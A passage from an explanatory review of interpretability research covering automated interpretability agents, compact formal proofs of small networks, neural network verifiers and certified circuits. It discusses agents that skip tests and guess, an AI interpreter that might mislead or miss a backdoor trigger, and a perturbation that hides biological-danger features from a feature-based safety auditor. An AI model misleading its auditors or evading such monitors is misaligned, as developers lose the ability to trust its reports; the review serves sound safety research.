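Better programming would fix some of this, but agents may also skip the test. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, using the same Claude model but not HYVE's fixed steps. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases, relied on observation in 12, and worked out the task from the examples without loading the network in 4. It still described as many tasks correctly as HYVE did. When the team removed HYVE's validation step, its task accuracy with Claude fell only from 75% to 65%. A good guess is often right on small, tidy programs, so a high score doesn't show that the agent tested its explanation.

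Guessing was less reliable in a more realistic case, a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Some of the circuit's ten components seem to hold the answer but hardly affect the output. Human raters judged that Claude described eight components correctly and two partly correctly, and that GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, mostly because it mistook signals that accompany the answer for causes of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's result shows that a model can do well on the benchmark and still get most of a more realistic circuit wrong.

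Newer models have a similar weakness. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to search the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder for the best match to a given concept. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for choosing features that respond to the concept but not to similar texts without it, close to the 98.9 scored by features that experts had selected. For choosing features that push the model's writing towards the concept, the best score was 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. Part of this gap is explained by the fact that the agents could measure only activations before submitting an answer, but they also frequently misread those measurements.

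### When the published answer is the problem

Researchers can also test an agent on circuits that people have already explained. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using six published circuits and an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each analysis of a component, and often agreed with the published explanations. A model given the results of a fixed set of experiments in a single prompt did about as well, so letting the agent design its own experiments brought no consistent improvement.

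This comparison may be weak evidence about either method, because the model could produce some of the answers without experiments. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the best-known circuit, which identifies who receives something in sentences like "John gave a drink to", it listed specific attention heads and their roles from memory. GPT-5, which judged the explanations, also recalled this circuit. Claude didn't seem to have memorized another circuit, but it could still guess the general algorithm without running an experiment.

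The team mixed the experimental results for the well-known circuit with shuffled values to test whether the agent was reasoning from the results or remembering the answer. Accuracy barely changed until shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply, so the agent did use the evidence. Its steady accuracy at lower noise levels could mean either that it detected the pattern despite the noise or that it remembered the answer.

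The published answers were sometimes doubtful too. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that disagreed with the label would lose marks, even though its description may be more accurate.

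They therefore tried a test that needs neither an expert nor a judge. If two attention heads really do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's output. The team swapped the weights that determine where each head looks, separately swapped those that determine what it copies, and averaged the two effects to get a distance between the heads. An agent's grouping of heads then gets the average of

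$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is a head's average distance from the others in its group and $b$ is its average distance from the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are tight and well separated, and a negative score means that many heads are in the wrong group.

On the five circuits tested, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the human experts' scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent found some real structure, but even the experts' groups were far from cleanly separated. A good grouping can also have wrong descriptions, since two interchangeable heads can share the same wrong label.

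### Whether anyone has to trust the interpreter

Suppose a language model investigates the email agent and reports that a certain attention head stops the agent from sending passwords outside the company. The model might be careless or have a reason to mislead. Olah's worry about using one AI to audit another applies here, but how much it matters depends on what evidence the model must provide.

A developer can check a model's report of a specific failure without trusting the model. If the model produces an email that makes the agent leak a password, the developer can send the agent that email and see whether it leaks the password. A numerical claim about an intervention is nearly as easy to check if the model provides its code. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built a system that ties each hypothesis to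 specific tests and records all of them.

The record of an agent's experiments has to include the failures. If a wrong explanation has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, an agent that independently tries 50 wrong explanations has a 92% chance of finding at least one that passes. Anyone who sees only the successful test will be misled, even if the test is genuine and the code runs perfectly. Khan and colleagues want failed and incomplete experiments to stay visible to human reviewers. Another safeguard is to retest the explanation on inputs the agent has never seen, as Tan and colleagues did with the features their agents submitted.

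Somebody also has to turn the explanation into a prediction. "This head checks the recipient" could mean that the head reads the recipient's address, name or company, and each meaning calls for a different experiment. An interpreting model that chooses the meaning after seeing the results can make almost any explanation pass. The model's honesty matters much less if the developer chooses the meaning beforehand and draws the test emails at random. The developer then learns how often the explanation holds for emails of that kind.

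Reports that nothing is wrong are much harder to check. Rerunning every recorded experiment confirms the results, but it does not show that the AI interpreter tried the one input that would have set off a backdoor. The developer has to rely on the interpreter's thoroughness, and no agent has yet shown that it is thorough enough. If the report includes a formal proof, the developer can check the proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, but still has to decide whether it proves the right property.

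## Whether an explanation can be turned into a proof about the whole network

A formal proof would settle many doubts about interventions and automated interpreters. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how to build one from a mechanistic explanation. They used tiny networks because formal reasoning takes a lot of work. Engineers have formally verified very few large software projects, and none is comparable to a large transformer. Researchers have since extended the method to other small networks, but not yet to a whole language model.

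### A network that finds the largest number

The network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. There are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. The network has one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. Gross and colleagues trained 151 versions from different random starting weights, and on average these were correct on 99.92% of inputs.

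Each of their theorems has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(l,\mathcal{M}(t))\big] \ge b,$$

where $t$ is an input, $l$ is the right answer, $\mathcal{M}(t)$ is the network's output, $f$ is a score and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs. Here $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all inputs are equally likely, so the theorem means that the network's accuracy is at least $b$. The same form can express a safety property. If $f$ were 1 whenever the email agent kept its passwords inside the company, a proof with $b = 1$ would show that it never leaks one, for emails drawn from $\mathcal{D}$.

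A proof has two parts. One is a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overstates the accuracy of any network with this design. The other is a record of that calculation for one particular network, which gives the lower bound $b$. The record makes up nearly all of the proof, so the team measures a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Trying every input is a valid but very long proof, while proving that accuracy is at least zero takes no work but tells us nothing about the network. An explanation is useful if it gives a high $b$ with far fewer operations than trying every input.

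The team analyzed one network in detail and then confirmed that the others work the same way. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. On the input 20, 43, 7, 40, the head therefore gives about 98% of its attention to 43. If 42 replaces 40, the share drops to about 77%, so the difficult inputs are those where the two largest numbers are close together. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the team removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, average accuracy stayed at about 99.9%.

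### Assuming the worst about everything else

Ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained parts of a network with zero or an average. If the network still works, that does not prove it always will, because on some input those parts may do more harm than their replacements. Gross and colleagues instead use pessimal ablation, which gives each unexplained part the value that would hurt the network's performance most. If the network still gives the right answer, the explained parts are enough to guarantee it.

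In one of their networks, attending to the largest number usually puts the right answer's logit at least 7 ahead of every other logit. But the head also gives some attention to smaller numbers, and what it copies from them can favour a wrong answer by about 43 in a typical bad case. If the smaller number is one below the largest, it gets about a third as much attention, which reduces the harm to about 13. This is still more than 7, so the argument fails for that input. If the smaller number is three below, the harm is about 1.1, and if it is four below, about 0.3. So when the largest number is well ahead, the argument doesn't require knowing exactly what the head copies from the others.

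A more careful proof can handle many of the closer cases too. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each number, so a mixture of small numbers can do no more harm than repeating the worst of them. To show that the network is right on 10, 50, 23, 31, the proof only has to check inputs that keep the 50 and the final 31 and use at most one other number from the list, such as 10, 50, 10, 31. (The proof treats the last number separately because the network produces its answer at that position.) Every input the proof checks therefore contains at most three different numbers, and there are only $64^3 = 262{,}144$ ways to choose three. The team calls this the cubic proof.

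### Shorter proofs with weaker bounds

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on all 151 networks. These four show the trade-off:

| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | $2^{47}$ (about 140 trillion) | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ (about 2 million) | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic without the "mean+diff" trick | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 |

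The cubic proof takes about one four-millionth of the computation needed to try every input, and it still shows that the network is at least 95% accurate. It fails to prove the network correct on about 790,000 inputs, although the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong.

Sub-cubic proofs save more work by never considering three numbers at once. This makes it harder to find the lowest value of a sum whose terms share a variable. Suppose the right answer's lead is $f + g$, and both terms depend on a variable $y$ that is either A or B:

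| $y$ | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 ± 1 |
| B | 10 | 0 ± 1 |

A third variable, $z$, determines the sign of the ±1. The lead is always at least 9. But a proof that uses the lowest value of each term separately gets 0 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, so it shows only that the lead is at least −1. This bound is far too low because $f$ is 0 only when $y$ is A, and $g$ is −1 only when $y$ is B.

The mean+diff trick moves the average of $g$ over to $f$. The average is 10 for A and 0 for B, so $f$ plus the average is 10 in both cases. What remains of $g$ is never below −1, which gives a bound of 9. If $f$ also depends on a variable $x$, the general rule is

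$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f(x,y)+g(y,z)] \;\ge\; \min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y)+\mathbb{E}_{z'}\,g(y,z')] + \min_{y,z}\,[g(y,z)-\mathbb{E}_{z'}\,g(y,z')].$$

The trick helps here only because $g$ depends much more on $y$ than on $z$, which is a fact about the mechanism. In the experiment, it doubled the accuracy that could be proved without making the proof noticeably longer. Across all 102 strategies, though, the proofs that used more understanding gave worse bounds, because they were also shorter and left out more detail. Among similar proofs, the bounds tended to be better for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

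The amount of computation saved grows quickly with the number of inputs. Networks that find the largest of twenty numbers have about $10^{36}$ possible inputs, and trying them all would take about $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and establishes an average accuracy of 88.4%.

However, sampling currently gives a much closer estimate of accuracy than the proof does. The team estimated from samples that these networks average about 99.5% accuracy, and 10,000 random inputs are enough to estimate a network's accuracy to within a few tenths of a percentage point. The proof removes the small risk of a misleading sample, but it allows more than twenty times as many errors as the networks actually make. Compact proofs would have to become much tighter before they could rule out rare failures better than testing does.

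### How small errors add up to an empty bound

Suppose a hundred unexplained parts of a network each add either +1 or −1 to a logit. If the signs are independent, the total is typically about +10 or −10, but if they all match, it is +100 or −100. A proof has to allow for these extremes unless it shows that the signs can't all match.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices together. Each matrix contains one or two strong patterns that fit the explanation, plus a remainder that looks like noise. In one network, the combined remainder changes the difference between any two numbers' scores by less than 1.85. This is harmless, since on the same scale raising a number by one adds about 7 to its score. But finding that limit requires multiplying the remainders together. The shortest proofs avoid that step, so they have to limit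 each remainder separately and then combine the limits.

| How the proof limits the combined remainder | Limit |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four remainders and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply together the most that each can stretch any list of numbers | 43 |
| Multiply together a cruder measure of size, the root of the sum of squared entries | 2,732 |

The remainder is the same size in every row, but therows differ in how tight a limit they prove on it. The scores for the numbers 0 and 63 are only about 440 apart, so a remainder as large as 2,732 could reverse any comparison between two numbers. The team later found a better rule that lowered the limit to 97 with about as little computation as the crudest method, and to under 6 if the proof multiplies some of the matrices. Even so, proofs that avoided multiplying out the attention matrices established only about 32% accuracy.

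The team speculates that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors stay small from layer to layer. One response is to estimate how the errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case, but the result is no longer a proof.

### Testing two published explanations

Proofs can also show which explanations are good enough to rely on. Two papers give different accounts of how small networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one do so. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and concluded instead that neurons sort the rearrangements into classes called cosets, for example according to where one object ends up.

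Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but do not fully explain how the neurons work together. They trained 100 networks on the 120 rearrangements of five objects, which form 14,400 pairs. In their explanation, a network's score for a possible answer depends only on how that answer differs from the right one. If this were exactly true, all pairs would be equivalent, so running the network on one would check them all.

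Real networks fit this description only approximately. The proof therefore constructs an idealised network that fits it exactly, calculates how far the right answer's logit is ahead of the others in that network, and bounds how much the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. The real network must be right on any input where the lead is larger than the possible difference.

All 100 networks were perfectly accurate. The new explanation proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. It proved nothing for about half of the networks, and the coset explanation proved nothing for any of them.

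When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks without a good bound, they found that many did not fit the new explanation. In some, for instance, the neurons covered only part of the combinations that the mechanism needs. The average bound was 91.7% among the 55 networks that had neither of the two departures from the explanation that they identified. They learned from the failed proofs that their understanding was incomplete, even though all 100 networks matched the published descriptions of individual neurons.

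Wu and colleagues repeated interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the coset explanation, this time on a network that the explanation could not fit. The results favored the explanation there too, so a good bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation than those interventions were. A bound that guarantees nothing is only weak evidence against an explanation, because whoever translates the explanation into a proof may be more pessimistic than necessary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened with the coset explanation.

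A developer who has several equally accurate networks can use one that has a proof, so it might not matter that half of the networks have no useful proof. Training several networks of this size takes little compute, but training several versions of a leading language model would be extremely expensive.

### MLP layers and deeper models

Transformers also have MLP layers, which the largest-number networks lacked. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied one in a network that adds two numbers on a 59-hour clock, so that 50 + 20 is 11. Earlier work had described what goes into this layer and what comes out, but not how the layer does the calculation. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in effect calculates the area of a thin rectangle, and that together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

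$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer, $k$ is one of a few frequencies the network uses, and $\phi$ varies from neuron to neuron. The right-hand side is largest when $c = a + b$, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

This explanation gives a quick way to bound the layer's error. The relevant curve never has a slope steeper than 2, so its height at any point differs from the height of a nearby rectangle by at most twice the distance between them. Adding up these maximum differences takes one step per neuron, with no need to try every pair of inputs. For the network's four main frequencies, the bounds on the relative error were between 48% and 70%, while the true errors were between 3% and 5%. The bounds are loose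 because the rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. These errors partly cancel, but the team did not know how to account for this efficiently. The result also covers only how well the layer approximates the integral, not whether the whole network adds correctly.

People had to work out each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a more general recipe based on crosscoders. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared list of features. The recipe could in principle turn any model's crosscoder into a proof. It follows the reconstruction error from layer to layer:

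$$\varepsilon^{l} \le K^{l}\,\varepsilon^{l-1} + \delta^{l}.$$

The error after layer $l$ is at most $\varepsilon^l$. The layer can magnify a difference in its input by at most a factor of $K^l$, and it adds new error $\delta^l$. If every layer can double a difference and adds 0.1 of new error, the limit is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 0.7 after three. After ten layers it is about 102, even if the actual error never gets much above 0.1.

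Some of the new error comes from features interacting inside an MLP layer. If one feature contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(3-2) = 1$, whereas treating the features separately gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(3)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-2) = 3$. A proof that considers one feature at a time has to allow for this difference, which is small only if a single feature dominates each neuron on each input.

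The experiments used a small language model that writes simple stories. With an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for, on average, 30% of the total contribution to a neuron. Penalising interactions during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to about 80% with 20% more reconstruction error. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered with the penalised crosscoder, compared with 10% for an ordinary one.

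The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but still too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (*Evaluating Explanations*, 2025) consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations, but say that getting informative bounds for much larger models is an open problem. They also cite forthcoming work on fine-tuning a network to match its explanation. This could leave less unexplained behaviour for a proof to cover, but developers would have to check that the fine-tuned network did not perform worse.

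### Extracting a program instead

Another option is to prove things about a program extracted from the network. Gross and colleagues mention concurrent 2024 work by Michaud and others, who used techniques inspired by mechanistic interpretability to extract programs automatically from small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads its input one piece at a time and carries a summary forward. The summary in these networks had two dimensions, while a language model's residual stream can have thousands for every token.

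A proof about the extracted program applies directly if developers use the program in place of the network, as Tegmark and Omohundro suggest. If they keep the network, they also need to prove that it behaves like the program, which brings back the problem of unexplained errors. Wu and colleagues needed a similar proof. Their idealised network was simple enough to check with a single run, but for about half of the real networks, they could not prove that the network stayed close enough to the idealised version.

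### What AI provers could change

AI systems that write formal proofs could do much of the work that limited Gross and colleagues, because a proof may be short even if it is hard to find.

In the largest-number proofs, for example, the sub-cubic proof depends on how far ahead the largest number must be in each case before the details of the smaller numbers stop mattering. The team's simplest method for finding these gaps takes longer than trying every input, but the finished proof only has to list the gaps and confirm that they work, which takes little compute. An AI prover could take over this kind of search, adapt old proofs to new networks, and look for improvements like the mean+diff trick. A better argument lowered the limit on the attention remainder from 2,732 to 97 with the same weights.

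An AI prover also doesn't need an argument that people find illuminating. Even if no human-readable argument shows why errors stay small across layers, there might be an inelegant proof that a computer can check in an hour. That proof would support a guarantee without giving anyone much understanding of the network.

Even a strong prover can't find a short proof if none exists. For example, a network might leak a password only if a cryptographic function turns the incoming email into one particular code. If no possible email produces that code, the network never leaks the password. But cryptographers design such functions to have no exploitable pattern, so there may be no proof of this much shorter than trying every email. Ordinary training probably doesn't produce anything so extreme, but nobody knows whether the noise in a large language model is easier to reason about. Trying stronger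 provers is one way to find out.

A prover also needs a statement to prove. "Output the largest of the four numbers" is a complete specification, and a uniform distribution over 16.8 million inputs takes one line to define. The email agent has no complete specification and no input distribution that is so easy to define. Suppose its developers define a password as any string on the company's current list, and a prover shows that the agent never sends a string on that list to an outside address. Even with a correct proof, the agent could still send out a password that an employee created this morning and that isn't on the list yet. An AI could suggest better definitions and look for cases they miss, but the developers would still have to choose one.

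## Whether circuits and replacement networks can be formally verified

Researchers had to invent a new argument for each of the compact proofs of average accuracy, whereas a neural network verifier is a general-purpose program that searches for proofs automatically. It takes a network, a set of inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, and tries to prove that no input in the set leads to an unsafe output. If it fails, it may find an input that leads to an unsafe output, or it may run out of time.

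Engineers built verifiers to check the behavior of neural networks, mostly image classifiers. In 2026, two groups applied them to explanations of networks, to check whether a circuit or a replacement network matches the original on every input in a region.

### How a verifier covers every input in a region

Small changes to the brightness of each pixel can turn one photograph into more images than any computer could test. A verifier therefore starts with a set that contains all these images, computes a set that must contain everything the first layer can produce from them, and repeats this for each later layer. If the final set contains no unsafe output, the network is safe on all the images. The sets are usually larger than necessary, so the verifier can fail to prove a true claim, but it never accepts a false one.

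The simplest sets are ranges, which ignore how numbers are related. If two neurons hold the same number $x$, somewhere between −1 and 1, their difference is always 0, but arithmetic on ranges allows anything from −2 to 2. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier that avoids this by writing values in terms of shared unknowns. It works with zonotopes, which are sets of the form

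$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_i \beta_i\, g_i \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1 \Big\},$$

where $c$ is the centre, each $g_i$ is a direction in which the set extends, and each $\beta_i$ is an unknown. Both neurons now hold $\beta_1$, so their difference is $\beta_1 - \beta_1 = 0$. Multiplying a zonotope by a weight matrix gives another zonotope, with no loss of precision.

The verifier loses precision at a ReLU because the function's graph bends at zero. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the verifier replaces $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with the sloping band $0.5x + 0.25 \pm 0.25$. The band contains the ReLU's graph and many points that are not on it.

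This extra room grows with depth. Suppose $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and a layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which always equals $x$. With a band for each ReLU, the verifier computes the output as $x \pm 0.5$, so it allows values from −1.5 to 1.5. A second layer of the same kind widens this range to ±2.25. After ten layers it is about ±58, although the true value is still between −1 and 1.

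The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem at $x = 0$. Both ReLUs are straight lines on each side of the bend, so the answer is exact. But every neuron whose input can be positive or negative may need its own split, and 50 such neurons can produce up to $2^{50}$ cases, about a quadrillion. The best verifiers compute quick, loose limits and split selectively.

### What verifiers can handle

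Developers of verifiers compare their tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or about 94%, proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, settled 3,108.

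The networks are small compared with current language models. The largest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the same maximum as in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). Some problems for this classifier allow only one pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 values in the image.

Transformers are harder to verify. One set of problems uses two deliberately shallow and narrow vision transformers, with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters each. They classify only about 60% of images correctly. The text classifier has about 4,000 parameters. Its input is 30 numbers that a language model has computed from a sentence, and the verifier does not check the language model.

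The difficulty of verification depends only partly on the number of parameters. The competition includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but only five of their inputs can vary. On the other hand, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions about six classifiers trained to be provably robust, even with 1,000 seconds per question.

Verifiers can also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, one gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and another gave 58. The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce a proof for every claim that a property holds. Without a proof, anyone who relies on the claim has to trust the verifier's code.

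### Running a circuit beside its network

Researchers usually check a circuit on a sample of inputs, so it might stop matching the network when those inputs change slightly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use α,β-CROWN to rule this out. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, give both the same input, and hold everything outside the circuit at a constant such as zero. The verifier then tries to prove that

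$$\| f_C(z) - f_G(z) \| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z}.$$

Here $f_G$ is the whole network, $f_C$ is the circuit, $\delta$ is the largest output difference the researchers will accept, and $\mathcal{Z}$ consists of small regions around the sample images.

A second check addresses the choice of replacement value, which can determine whether a component looks important. The circuit processes a fixed image, while the components outside it are given any activations they could have on images in a region. The verifier tries to prove that none of these activations moves the circuit's output too far from the network's. This covers a continuous range of replacement values, whereas ordinary ablation tests only one.

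To find a circuit, the algorithm removes components one at a time, much as ACDC does, and keeps each removal only if the remaining circuit passes the test. Hadad and colleagues compared a version that tests on sampled images with one that requires a proof from the verifier. They used each version to find 100 circuits on each of four datasets. A circuit counts as robust if it matches the network throughout the region.

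| Images | Sampled: robust | Sampled: time | Sampled: parts | Proved: robust | Proved: time | Proved: parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 100% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 100% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 100% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 100% | 180 s | 6.8 |

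The 100% figures are true by construction, since the algorithm removes a part only when the verifier approves. The results for sampled circuits are more informative. On TaxiNet, fewer than one in ten of them matched the network throughout the region. The proved circuits had only about one to three more parts on average, but took thousands of times as long to find.

Circuits found by ablation also did poorly on the second check. Across the four datasets, 38% to 58% of those found by zero ablation passed, as did 33% to 63% of those found by mean ablation.

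These were small image classifiers, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only on networks that verifiers can handle. It should work on larger networks as verifiers improve.

### Four meanings of "smallest"

A circuit with unnecessary parts can match the network perfectly and still give a misleading picture of how it works. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards for a minimal circuit, using a toy network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are each 0 or 1. The network has six components:

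$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The network combines all six components with XOR ($\oplus$). Anything XORed with itself gives 0, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the output is always $x_2$.

| Standard | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some part breaks the circuit | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
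| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | $v_1$ |

Removing $v_2$ alone from the locally minimal circuit leaves $x_2 \oplus x_1$, which is wrong, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which is correct. Testing one part at a time would therefore make all three parts look essential, although two are unnecessary. Self-repair causes the opposite mistake, because each of two backups looks unnecessary when the other is present.

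The circuits $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ both match the network on every input, but they compute the output differently. A proof that a circuit is faithful therefore doesn't show that it is the only faithful one, even if it has no removable parts.

Removing parts one at a time always gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. The toy network lacks this property, since $v_1$ works alone but fails together with $v_2$. Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds when circuits must pass both of their checks, provided that the region for replacement values includes the region for inputs and that mixtures of activations from different inputs count as possible replacements.

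An algorithm can sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. If every circuit that lacks both parts A and B fails, every working circuit must contain at least one of them. The algorithm collects groups like this and calculates the fewest parts needed to include at least one from each group. No working circuit can be smaller than that. In some runs, the circuit found by removing one part at a time was this size, so it was the smallest possible.

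### Circuits that survive a change of examples

Circuits also depend on the examples researchers use to find them. Changing a few photographs of crocodiles may produce a different "crocodile" circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) guarantee that small changes to the examples will not change which parts belong in the circuit. Hadad and colleagues instead ask whether a fixed circuit matches the network when the input changes.

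For images, the method deletes each example with 60% probability, uses the rest to find a circuit, and repeats this 1,000 times. A part enters the certified circuit only if the evidence shows that it would appear in more than 95% of such runs.

Now suppose someone adds one photograph. On average, 60% of runs delete it again, so it can affect at most 40% of them. A part with 95% support therefore keeps at least 55%, which is still a majority. The same reasoning gives the number of changes that the guarantee covers:

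$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\tau$ is the required share of runs, $p$ is the probability of deletion, and the brackets mean rounding down. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, $r$ is 1. Deleting more examples increases $r$, which reached 59 in some experiments, but leaves less data for each run. Because the method estimates each part's support from a limited number of runs, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

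This method doesn't need a verifier and works with any algorithm for finding circuits, so it can handle larger networks. For a number-comparison task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit used 1% of the network's connections and an ordinary one used 4%. Both were 100% accurate.

The results on images are harder to interpret. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, certified circuits in one classifier were 94% accurate, while the full network was only 7% accurate. This gap is strange because a circuit is supposed to describe what the network does. It may be partly because the test gives each circuit only images of its own class, so a circuit that labeled every image a crocodile would score 100% on crocodiles.

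A stable circuit can also be consistently wrong. If every photograph shows a crocodile in muddy water, the circuit found in every run could include neurons that detect muddy water. Anani and colleagues warn that the guarantee is relative to the chosen examples and that people may mistake a certified explanation for a complete one.

### Features that change with a synonym

Ladner and Althoff apply verification to the sparse autoencoders and transcoders that researchers use to interpret language models. They imagine a safety auditor who blocks a request if its most active features suggest danger. Their example is a question about how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online. At the word "culture", four of the eight most active features in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B related to biology, including one for mould growth and one for cellular processes.

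They then considered replacing one earlier word with a synonym, such as "someone" with "somebody". They drew a box around the activations that such changes produce and searched it for a point that would hide the danger. They found one where all four biological features had dropped out of the top eight.

That point may not correspond to any real sentence. The box allows each number in the activation to vary separately, so it includes many combinations that none of the paraphrases produces. The example therefore shows that a small change in activations can hide the biological features, but it doesn't show that writing "somebody" hides them.

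The same caution applies to their wider test, which covered five families of models. They measured the overlap between the top 20 features before and after each attack, dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Changing one word reduced the overlap to between 0.27 and 0.70 in the worst layer, depending on the model and the type of replacement network. An overlap of 0.27 means that the lists share eight or nine features. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.05 and 0.38.

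Ladner and Althoff cite work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features. An auditor might therefore see a "pathogen" feature with one autoencoder but not with another trained on the same model.

Sometimes the features should change because the model's answer has changed. GPT-2 predicted a different next token for 21% of the one-word paraphrases. Low feature overlap alone can't show whether the explanation or the model is unstable, so the researchers also need to know how closely the replacement network matches the model.

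### Limiting the error of a replacement network

To measure this, Ladner and Althoff run a transcoder beside the MLP layer it replaces and subtract one output from the other. The verifier looks for the smallest $\delta$ for which it can prove that

$$\| \mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h) \|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H},$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the box around the paraphrases and the left-hand side is the largest error in any single number. For a sparse autoencoder, they compare the activation with its copy. A separate search for bad cases shows how large the error can actually get, so the true worst case lies between the two results. For one-word changes in Llama 3.2 1B, the median results for an autoencoder at layer 1 were 0.055 from the search and 0.225 from the proof.

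In GPT-2, both figures rise in later layers. The search also finds larger errors there, so the verifier's loose enclosures can't be the only reason for the rise. Ladner and Althoff think the later layers of their replacement networks may be too unfaithful to interpret meaningfully.

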